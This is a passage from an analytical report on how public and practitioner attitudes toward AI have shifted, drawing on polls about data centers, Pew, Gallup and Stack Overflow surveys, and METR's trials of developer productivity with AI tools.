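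If attitudes depend on how costs are distributed, changing the distribution should change attitudes, and some evidence suggests it would. In Global Strategy Group's poll, voters opposed a local data center by 9 points but supported one that ran on clean energy by 31 points. Climate Power promotes clean energy, so the true effect may be smaller. National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked Americans who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% said it would take more than $1 million.

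About four in five respondents were not supporters at first. If $10,000 each really won over half of them, support would rise from under 20% to nearly 60%. The institute estimates the cost at $240 million for a median-sized county. People asked to name a price have a reason to ask for more than they would accept, though some who named a modest sum might refuse it once construction started.

Residents also want a say in whether data centers are built near them. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports overwhelming support for giving them a binding vote. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezoning. Some of them may have objected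 to the council making the decision as much as to the data centers.

San Franciscans, however, came to like robotaxis despite having little say over them, so having a say can't be essential to acceptance. California regulators decide where the cars may carry paying passengers, and in August 2023 they allowed a large expansion over city officials' objections. Having a say probably matters more when people can't opt out and get little in return.

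### Neighbors of nuclear plants and wind farms

Research on energy projects suggests that opposition to a proposal often fades once the site is running. The Dutch researcher Maarten Wolsink described a U-shaped pattern for wind farms, in which support is high before anyone proposes a particular site, drops during planning and recovers after construction. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory conducted a national survey, published in 2019, of about 1,700 Americans living within five miles of a wind turbine. Only 8% had a negative attitude toward the turbine, and 57% had a positive one.

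People who live near US nuclear plants also tend to view nuclear power more favorably than the general public does, although much of the evidence comes from surveys the industry paid for.

Some of this goodwill is a selection effect. In the wind survey, people who had moved in after the turbines went up were more positive than people who already lived there, probably because buyers who hate turbines can look elsewhere. People who thought the planning process had been fair were also more positive. Fair treatment may have won them over, but people who are annoyed by a turbine may also remember its planning as unfair.

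The data center polls match part of the U shape. Hostility is greatest in rural counties with active disputes, while attitudes in counties with working data centers are similar to those in the rest of the country. But there is no sign yet that long-term neighbors become more favorable than other people. Support has fallen sharply in Virginia, where residents have had the most time to get used to data centers.

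One possible reason is that construction in Virginia has never stopped. A wind farm's neighbors can get used to a fixed number of turbines, while people in Loudoun County live beside old data centers and face proposals for new ones. Data centers also need few permanent workers for their size, so fewer neighbors have a personal reason to welcome them. A nuclear plant employs hundreds of people for decades, and wind companies pay rent to the farmers whose land they use.

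### Whether local disputes change views of AI

Pollsters disagree about whether opponents of data centers object to the buildings or to AI. Seb Wride of Public First, which ran the poll Route Fifty describes, thinks the opposition reflects "growing concern about AI in general." Lundry thinks the November votes were about the cost of living, with data centers as its most visible symbol.

Two studies that compared data centers with other facilities reached opposite conclusions. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans about four kinds of projects. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants (0.37) and car factories (0.57). Expected effects on quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor,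 including electricity prices. The political scientist who designed the survey concluded that people judge data centers the way they judge other big industrial projects.

The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three facilities but judge a data center by their opinion of the AI industry.

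The earlier survey can't rule this out, because it compared only local effects, not attitudes toward AI. "Quality of life" is also so broad that it may partly measure whether people want the project at all. Data centers became a much bigger political issue in the months between that survey and the more recent experiment.

A wording test suggests that the building matters more to people than its connection to AI. Change Research (2026) described data centers to some voters as powering technologies such as AI and to others as facilities that store and process data. Mentioning AI raised opposition to building them nationally from 51% to 55% but barely changed opposition to building them locally. However, by April 2026 many people probably thought of AI whether or not the question mentioned it.

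These disputes don't yet seem to have turned the country further against AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months, while the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. Support for more regulation didn't change. This counts against Wride's idea that *growing* concern about AI is behind the opposition, though people who were already uneasy about AI may have directed that unease at local data centers.

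The Annenberg survey is national, so few of its respondents are likely to have lived through a local fight over a data center. Views of AI could have hardened in places like Wilmington without changing the national average.

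## Why use of AI has risen without public worry falling

People who use AI view it more favorably than people who don't, and far more people use it than a few years ago. Yet the US public as a whole has not warmed to AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, though Pew changed the wording of the question in the last year. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both years.

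### When Americans became worried

The table gives the percentage of each age group that was more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
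| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in public worry came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December survey, and AI was constantly in the news over the following months. The 2021 figure is not strictly comparable because the question then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs," as Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes.

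Bad experiences with ChatGPT are unlikely to explain the 14-point rise in concern. Only 18% of adults had used it by 2023, so more than three quarters of those users would have had to become concerned to account for the rise. Concern also rose slightly more among people aged 65 and over than among people under 30, although older people use ChatGPT much less. Most of the newly concerned had probably only heard or read about it.

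Overall concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults are also the heaviest users. YPulse's *Even though Gen Z is most worried about AI, they've used chatbots* (2026), which relays Pew's data, reports that 66% of adults under 30 have used a chatbot, up from 55% in 2024. Yet 48% of them expect AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over, and they are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity as help it.

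By Gallup's measure, Americans became less negative about AI for a while. The share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. The two pollsters disagree about the years in between, but both find roughly as much negativity now as in 2023, and a sharp rise among the young.

The Quinnipiac University Poll found a faster change between April 2025 and March 2026. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%, while the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. The share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, and the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Much of the rise in pessimism may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion, and less of it from former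 optimists.

The pattern was different in households with incomes above $200,000, whose members use AI at work the most. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 60% of them expected AI to do more good than harm, while 30% expected more harm than good. A year later the figures were 52% and 41%, so many people even in this group seem to have become less optimistic. The group is small, though, and some of the change could be due to chance.

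Some people who are happy with AI in their own lives still worry about it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University survey of 1,505 US adults, in which 65% had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Among users, 45% thought AI had improved their creativity and 8% thought it had worsened it, and the figures for critical thinking were similar. But 69% of all adults surveyed expected AI to weaken the bonds between people, and 64% expected it to undermine people's sense of purpose.

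Users learn little from good experiences with a chatbot about what AI will do to other people's friendships or jobs, so it makes sense that these experiences don't remove those worries. This can't be the whole explanation, because Quinnipiac asked people about their *own* daily lives and still found growing pessimism.

### How worry can rise while use spreads

An invented example shows how users can stay less worried than non-users while the public as a whole becomes more worried. In year one, 30% of the public use AI, and 30% of users and 55% of non-users are concerned about it, so 47.5% of the public are concerned (0.30 × 30 + 0.70 × 55). In year two, 65% use AI, and concern has risen to 45% among users and 65% among non-users, which brings the total to 52%.

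If the shares within the two groups had stayed at 30% and 55%, the spread of use alone would have lowered the total by almost 9 points, to about 39%. But the shift within both groups added about 13 points.

This calculation assumes a familiarity effect, in which new users become as relaxed about AI as earlier users were. If the gap between the groups is entirely a selection effect, the total stays at 47.5% however many people use AI.

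The share of people concerned about AI can still rise within both groups in that case, because late adopters differ from early ones. Suppose 45% of the new users were concerned all along, which is more than among existing users but less than among the remaining non-users. When they switch groups, the share concerned rises to 38% among users and 65% among non-users, although nobody has changed their mind.

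| | Use AI | Users concerned | Non-users concerned | Everyone concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 30% | 30% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Year two, if new users become like earlier ones | 65% | 30% | 55% | 39% |
| Year two, if nobody changes their mind | 65% | 38% | 65% | 47.5% |
| Year two, as it happened | 65% | 45% | 65% | 52% |

Late adopters can therefore explain why concern hasn't fallen but not why it has risen, because the last 4.5 points could only come from some people becoming concerned.

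The flat Pew trend is surprising only to the extent that using AI itself causes the gap between users and non-users. Experiments suggest that using AI has only a small or short-lived effect on views of its impact on society, so the spread of use probably pushed worry down by much less than the 9 points in the example.

Rising use could have lowered concern among young adults only slightly, because many of them already used chatbots in 2024 and their use rose by 11 points in two years. Even if using AI caused the whole 25-point gap in the example, an 11-point rise in use would lower concern by less than 3 points. Pew found that concern among young adults rose by 16 points over the same period.

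### What could have made people more worried

Required use at work is one possible cause. Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans believe AI will positively impact society* notes that some businesses are "really pushing their employees" to use AI. An employee who uses a chatbot because her manager insists becomes a user without coming to like AI, so she raises the share of users who are concerned. She adds to the number of concerned Americans only if using AI makes her more worried, perhaps because she watches it do tasks she used to be paid for.

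None of these polls asked whether people had chosen to use AI, so they provide no direct evidence of how much required use matters. Required use at work is a poor explanation for the change among young adults. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 21% of employed members of Generation Z (born from 1997 on) used AI to do their jobs, compared with 37% of millennials and 39% of Generation X. Some young adults may have had to use it for school or college instead.

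News about AI is a more promising explanation, because it can reach both users and non-users. It also fits the jump in worry in 2023, when most people had never used a chatbot. News about jobs may explain much of the more recent change. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Quinnipiac found that the share of all adults expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year, and among Generation Z it reached 81%.

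People's worries about AI and jobs seem to be mostly about the wider job market. In the same Quinnipiac poll, only 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, though this was up from 21%. People can use a chatbot to help judge whether it could do their own work, but they rely more on news and friends to judge how AI will affect the rest of the economy. Young people looking for a first job have a particular reason to pay attention to the wider market.

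This evidence is circumstantial, because people who come to dislike AI for other reasons may also become more likely to believe it will destroy jobs. A panel study that recorded which news people had seen would be a better test.

The recent change in mood extends beyond the US. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. In 2026, however, Ipsos (2026) found that this view had become less common in 17 of 28 countries. Whatever caused the decline probably reached many countries at once, so American events alone can't explain it.

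### Gallup's study of 37 countries

Gallup, working with Microsoft, runs the largest recent comparison of attitudes toward AI across countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports the first results, from 37 countries. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between April and July 2026, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026).

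*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more people expressed positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries, all but the US, Egypt and Palestine. Majorities of people aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives in 25 countries, but majorities expected it to be good for their country in only 18.

Frequent users in most places trusted AI more and worried about it less. The fullest figures are in Antipov (2026), in *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом*, which gives the share of people worried about AI by how often they use it:

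| Worried about AI | Daily users | Less frequent users | Never used AI | All who are aware of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 80% | 74% | 74% |
| Canada | 54% | 72% | 69% | 64% |

The 68% figure for American daily users looks right, since Begeek also reports it and it is consistent with the other three US figures. Gallup asked about each emotion separately, so those 68% are not necessarily more worried than hopeful. The figure is also approximate. If three in ten of the Americans interviewed were daily users, about the average for the Western countries in the study, it comes from some 300 people and has a margin of error of at least 5 points. The difference between daily users and people who have never used AI could therefore be chance, but the 12-point difference between daily and less frequent users probably isn't.

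In both countries, people who used AI occasionally were slightly more worried than people who had never used it. This matters for the American trend because many new users are presumably occasional ones. In the US, 74% of people who had never used AI were worried, compared with 80% of occasional users and 68% of daily users. If new users were split evenly between daily and occasional use, and came to worry as much as others in their group, the national total wouldn't change, because the average of 68% and 80% is 74%.

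Trust in AI's accuracy rises much more steeply with use. In the US, 45% of daily users had high trust in AI to give accurate information, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of less frequent users and 8% of people who had never used it. This could easily be a selection effect, since people who distrust a chatbot's answers have little reason to consult it every day. In the experiments with office and coding assistants, trust barely changed when people started using the tools.

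Gallup doesn't claim to know which way the cause runs. Diego-Rosell told 404 Media, a technology news site, that causality was "the biggest unanswered question," according to Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*. (Gault's article gives 43% as the median share of adults who use AI daily. That is the share who have *ever* used it. Singapore has the highest daily use in the study, at 46%.)

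Daily use of AI is higher in the countries where the most people worry about it, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West." Comparing people within countries gives a different picture. The US had the highest share of worried people, followed by the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%), the UK (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%). On average, 29% of adults in these seven countries used AI daily, compared with 17% in the other 30.

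Heavy use of AI doesn't by itself seem to make a country worried about it. Singapore and China both have a larger share of daily users than the Western average (35%). Yet among people who were aware of AI, more than 80% in Singapore expected it to improve their daily lives, and 90% in China reported positive feelings about it. The worried Western countries must therefore differ from these two in some other way.

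Part of the difference between countries may come from who is asked. Gallup asks people about their attitudes to AI only if they have heard of it, as 96% of adults have in Singapore but only 12% in Malawi. That 12% probably have more education and better internet access than most Malawians. This makes comparisons with the poorest countries unreliable, but it can't explain why Americans are so much more worried than Singaporeans.

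### Why some countries worry more than others

Economic outlook is the explanation with the most evidence. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* compares Ipsos polling with national income and finds that respondents in every country with a GDP per person below $36,000, adjusted for local prices, expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI on balance. It also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, in which those in more developed countries had lower expectations of AI's economic effects. AI might help a poorer country make up for a shortage of doctors or engineers, while in a richer country it competes with people who already have those jobs.

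More recent surveys have found similar results. A separate Pew survey of 37 countries found that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). People there were also more likely than people in middle-income countries to expect job losses (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). In a 15-country poll described by GZERO Media (2026), people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic, with especially strong fears about white-collar and entry-level jobs.

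*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 47 countries in which 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. The differences between the two groups of countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

But that study probably exaggerates the difference. Its figure of 80% for regular AI use in emerging economies is so far above Gallup's figures that its respondents there may be unusually well connected. The two studies' results also differ for Egypt. Gillespie and colleagues list it among the six countries with the most consistently positive pattern, while in Gallup's study it is one of three countries where negative feelings were more common than positive ones. The surveys were at least a year apart and asked different questions, but differences in who answered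 seem at least as likely to explain the conflicting results.

The tendency for richer countries to be less optimistic about AI also has some large exceptions. Singapore, Israel and South Korea are rich and fairly optimistic. Brazil is much poorer than the US, but Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found in 2025 that roughly half of adults in both countries were more concerned than excited.

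Trust in institutions could account for some of these exceptions. People who think their government will control AI, or that companies will develop it in the public interest, have less reason to worry about it. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies had more confidence in industry and in existing safeguards. Pew Research Center's 2025 survey found that people who were more enthusiastic about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. Americans have little of this confidence. Only 5% told Quinnipiac that the people or organizations leading AI development represented their interests, while 47% thought they did not.

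But people who like AI for other reasons may also be more willing to trust whoever is in charge of it. In countries where criticizing the government is risky, survey answers may also overstate trust.

Diego-Rosell suggests that general mood may matter too, since people who already feel worried or stressed may feel the same way about AI. This is a natural explanation for Palestine, but he says the data can't separate feelings about AI from wider circumstances. The explanation fits several of the worried Western countries badly, such as the Netherlands and New Zealand, which regularly rank among the world's happier countries.

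Media coverage is a plausible reason that worry hasn't fallen, but this explanation is mostly untested. Gault points out that Americans have spent months hearing from company insiders that AI could end all life on Earth. English-language news could carry the same warnings abroad, and English is an official or main language in six of Gallup's seven worried Western countries. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found a similar divide, which suggests that the "Worried West" pattern may be partly specific to English-speaking countries. Gallup's first results don't include Germany or France, so they can't yet be used to test this.

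However, a shared language is not enough to spread worry. English is also widely used in Singapore, India and Nigeria, where people are relatively relaxed about AI. If alarming news raises worry, it probably does so most where people already expect to lose from AI or don't trust anyone to control it.

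## How expectations rise and fall among people who work with AI

The US public is about as worried about AI as it was in 2023, but many people who use AI for skilled work have changed their minds since then, in both directions. The best-known account of such swings is the hype cycle, a curve that Gartner, a technology research and consulting company, introduced in 1995. Gartner publishes charts every year showing where it thinks dozens of technologies stand on the curve.

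### The hype cycle and its critics

The hype cycle plots expectations against time and has five stages. It begins with an *innovation trigger*, such as a breakthrough or a striking demonstration, often before anyone has a product to sell. At the *peak of inflated expectations*, news coverage and a few early successes have pushed expectations beyond what the technology can do. When projects disappoint and some suppliers fail, expectations drop into the *trough of disillusionment*. On the *slope of enlightenment*, the remaining suppliers improve their products and users learn where the technology helps. On the *plateau of productivity*, ordinary buyers adopt the technology and expect roughly what it delivers.

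Gartner put generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle in 2023 and in the trough in 2025. Troughs are familiar to AI researchers, whose field went through "AI winters" in the 1970s and late 1980s, when earlier promises failed and funding dried up.

The hype cycle is unreliable as a general law, though. *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) followed technologies through Gartner's charts and found that many did not move along the curve as predicted. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) reviewed the wider research and also found inconsistent support. The investor Michael Mullany went through Gartner's emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, had moved through roughly the whole cycle. More than 50 appeared for only one year, although Gartner may have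 renamed some of them.

Gartner has also labeled the vertical axis "visibility" in some years and "expectations" in others, without giving a unit for either. Counts of news articles could measure visibility and surveys could measure expectations, but the two might peak years apart. Critics also point out that the curve seems to combine a hump of excitement with a slow rise in the technology's maturity. These have no common unit, so nothing determines how high the plateau should be compared with the peak. Without a measure, it is hard to show that a technology has left the curve, because people can always describe a failed one as still in the trough.

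### Developers use AI more and like it less

Software developers have the longest record of regular surveys. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI tools every year since 2023. The share of respondents who used them rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The table combines results from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

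| Share of respondents | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% | Question changed |
| Favorable toward using AI in their work | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Unfavorable | 6% | 20% | 22% |
| Trust the accuracy of AI's output | 43% | 33% | Question changed |
| Distrust it | 30% | 46% | Question changed |

The most common complaint in 2025, from 66% of respondents, was about AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite." 45% also complained that debugging AI-generated code took longer. The two complaints are probably connected, because a mistake in code that looks right can take longer to find than one that makes the code fail at once.

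However, part of the fall between 2024 and 2025 seems to come from a change in who answered. In 2024, 60,907 people answered the question on use but only 37,302 answered the one on trust, almost exactly the number who used AI. The number who answered the favorability question matches the number who used AI or planned to. In 2025, nearly everyone who answered the question on use answered the other two as well. So the 2025 figures include developers who avoid AI, who were mostly left out of the 2024 figures.

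If no non-users trusted AI's accuracy in 2025, then 42% of users did, almost the same as the 43% in 2024. If 15% of non-users trusted it, the figure for users would be 38%, and trust would have fallen by about half as much as the published figures suggest. Similarly, if none of the developers who had ruled out using AI were favorable toward it, 71% of the rest were, compared with 72% in 2024. Trust among users probably did fall somewhat, but Stack Overflow probably overstated the decline when it announced that trust had dropped sharply. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a fall from 40% to 29%, which doesn't match the survey's own figures.

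The 2026 survey is better evidence that users have become less favorable toward AI. Fewer than 1% of people who answered its trust question chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools," so most respondents were presumably users, as in 2024. Their favorability was 10 points lower than in 2024. But some of the drop may come from late adopters who were already skeptical, rather than from developers changing their minds.

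Stack Overflow presents 2026 as a recovery in trust, with 87% of respondents having some trust in AI's output compared with 31% the year before, but the two figures come from different questions. In 2026, Stack Overflow asked *when* people trust AI, and the 87% includes anyone who trusts it for low-risk tasks only. The most common answer, from 48%, was that they trust AI when they can easily verify its output. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions, and 12% did not trust it for most tasks. A developer who checks everything could have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and been counted in the 87% in 2026 without changing their opinion.

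Developers are handing more work to AI despite their doubts. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller survey from April, found that 37% of respondents used AI agents at work daily, up from 14% in 2025. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human help. Developers who use AI daily are also somewhat more favorable toward it than average (71% versus 62%), according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

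None of these surveys used a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that people who visit Stack Overflow often are more likely to see the survey. Chatbots now answer many questions that developers used to take to the site, so those who still visit often may be unusually skeptical of AI.

### Scientists lowered their expectations in a single year

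The academic publisher Wiley found a similar pattern among scientists in its ExplanAItions studies. The first drew on surveys in 2024, including one with 4,946 responses described in *Wiley study identifies emerging AI research applications* (2025). The second surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025. *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* compares the results:

| Researchers' answers | 2024 | 2025 |
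|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 57% | 84% |
| Use AI for research and publication tasks | 45% | 62% |
| Concerned about inaccuracies and hallucinations | 51% | 64% |
| Concerned about privacy and security | 47% | 58% |
| Share of possible uses where they think AI already outperforms humans | Over half | Under a third |

The last row is the most interesting, because researchers lowered their estimates even though AI systems improved between the two surveys. Wiley thinks firsthand experience corrected inflated expectations, which is plausible, although different people may have answered each year. In 2025, 85% of the researchers still thought AI had made them more efficient, and close to three-quarters thought it had improved both the quantity and quality of their work. Someone can find AI very useful for tidying up a draft and still decide that it reviews papers less well than a colleague does.

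Researchers at companies thought AI outperformed humans in 50% of possible uses, while researchers overall thought it did in 30%. Those at companies were also more likely to get AI tools from their employers (58% versus 40%), so some may have been judging better systems. Most researchers (70%) used a free tool, and on average only 11% had heard of each specialized research tool in the survey. Low opinions of AI in these results are therefore often based on free chatbots.

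### Developers who felt faster and were slower

A randomized trial in early 2025 found that experienced developers could not tell how well AI worked for them, an ability that surveys like these depend on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on their projects, which were large, mature and open-source, meaning anyone can read and improve the code. Each programmer listed real tasks from their to-do list and predicted how long they would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

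The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. For a task that would take an hour without AI, that means:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| What developers forecast | 46 minutes |
| What they believed afterward | 48 minutes |
| What METR measured | 71 minutes |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study included only 16 developers. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer, meaning that effects in this range are reasonably compatible with the data. But even a 2% slowdown would be far from the 20% time saving developers thought they had made.

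One likely reason for the mistake is that AI changed how the developers spent their time. Screen recordings showed that when they used AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Waiting takes less effort than programming, so an hour with AI may feel shorter than it is.

METR also asked outside experts for forecasts. Machine-learning experts predicted a saving of 38%, and economists predicted 39%. The developers, who knew the code best, were less wrong than either group, and expertise in AI does not seem to have helped.

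This result complicates the idea that experience corrects inflated expectations, because the developers' estimate moved by only four points after they had used the tools on dozens of real tasks. Someone who misjudges how well a tool performs may stay pleased with it. The roughly 69% of agent users who told Stack Overflow in 2025 that agents had increased their productivity were therefore partly reporting how they felt about agents.

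The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to people working on code they knew extremely well. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

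The true saving was probably larger. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. One of the original participants was torn about returning because "I really like using AI!" Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made working without AI even less attractive. Developers' reluctance to work without AI therefore kept out of the trial the people and tasks that AI probably helped most.

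Developers' estimates of how much AI helps them have kept rising. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. Looking back, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025, around when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so their findings don't contradict each other, but the difference is a reason to be careful with the 2026 figures.

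METR's staff, who know about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR could check public work by two of the seven people who gave the most extreme answers, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

### Experts who became more optimistic

Some practitioners have revised their views sharply upward. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and once led AI work at Tesla, thought people were overselling coding agents. About three months later he described a "phase shift" in what the agents could do, according to *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026), a post on a personal blog. His doubts came first, which is the reverse of the hype cycle's order.

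The doubts many researchers expressed in 2025 also look less justified now. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, mostly researchers. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly, AI that can match humans at most intellectual tasks.

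Models have since improved faster than many of these respondents probably expected. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, in May 2025 (Chollet and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

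The 76% may still be right. They were answering a question about scaling current approaches, and AI companies have changed their training methods as well as using more computing power. People also disagree about what would count as general intelligence. But anyone who took the survey as a sign that progress was about to stall was badly mistaken.

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews leading AI researchers on his podcast, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in November, in large part because of the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. But in a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate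 of 2040 for full automation.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a more sobering result the same month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work, with the results graded by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to stick with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

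Patel's optimism and Epoch's result are compatible, because Patel was forecasting where AI is heading and Epoch was measuring what it can do now. Together they suggest why people who work with the same models can form different opinions of them. A mathematician who has watched AI get much better at mathematics and an analyst who has to rewrite its report are both judging from their own experience.

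### Why practitioners change their minds

A practitioner's opinion of AI can change because her expectations were wrong, the tools have improved, or AI has changed her position at work. Surveys rarely separate these causes, which can have opposite effects.

Corrected expectations are easiest to see when the tool and the job change little, as in the eight-week North Carolina pilot, where employees found Copilot less useful than they had hoped. They are also the most likely explanation for the fall in researchers' opinions in Wiley's surveys. If better tools raised those opinions over the same year, the correction must have lowered them by more than the overall fall.

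Better tools can change an opinion that was accurate when the person formed it. Someone who found coding agents unreliable in mid-2025 and relies on them now may have been right both times. In a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make an AI training program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it shows that the tools improved but not how much either one helped compared with working without AI. A similar study could measure attitudes by asking both groups afterward what they thought of AI.

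A change in people's role at work can affect how they feel about AI, whether or not the AI works well. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, thinks that with AI "every individual becomes almost a manager of agents." Some developers will welcome this and others will miss writing code. The share of respondents who were happy at work fell from 24% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, and 33% were unhappy. The share working alone as freelancers or owners rose from 4% to 10%, which could reflect new opportunities, layoffs or both. In the April survey, half of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers. Executives gain if AI lets a smaller team do the same work, but the people on that team may not.

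These figures don't link job satisfaction to opinions of AI, so they are weak evidence about how much position affects those opinions. A useful study would survey the same developers each year about what they expect AI to do, how well it performs, and what has happened to their jobs.

### Chinese painters from 2021 to 2025

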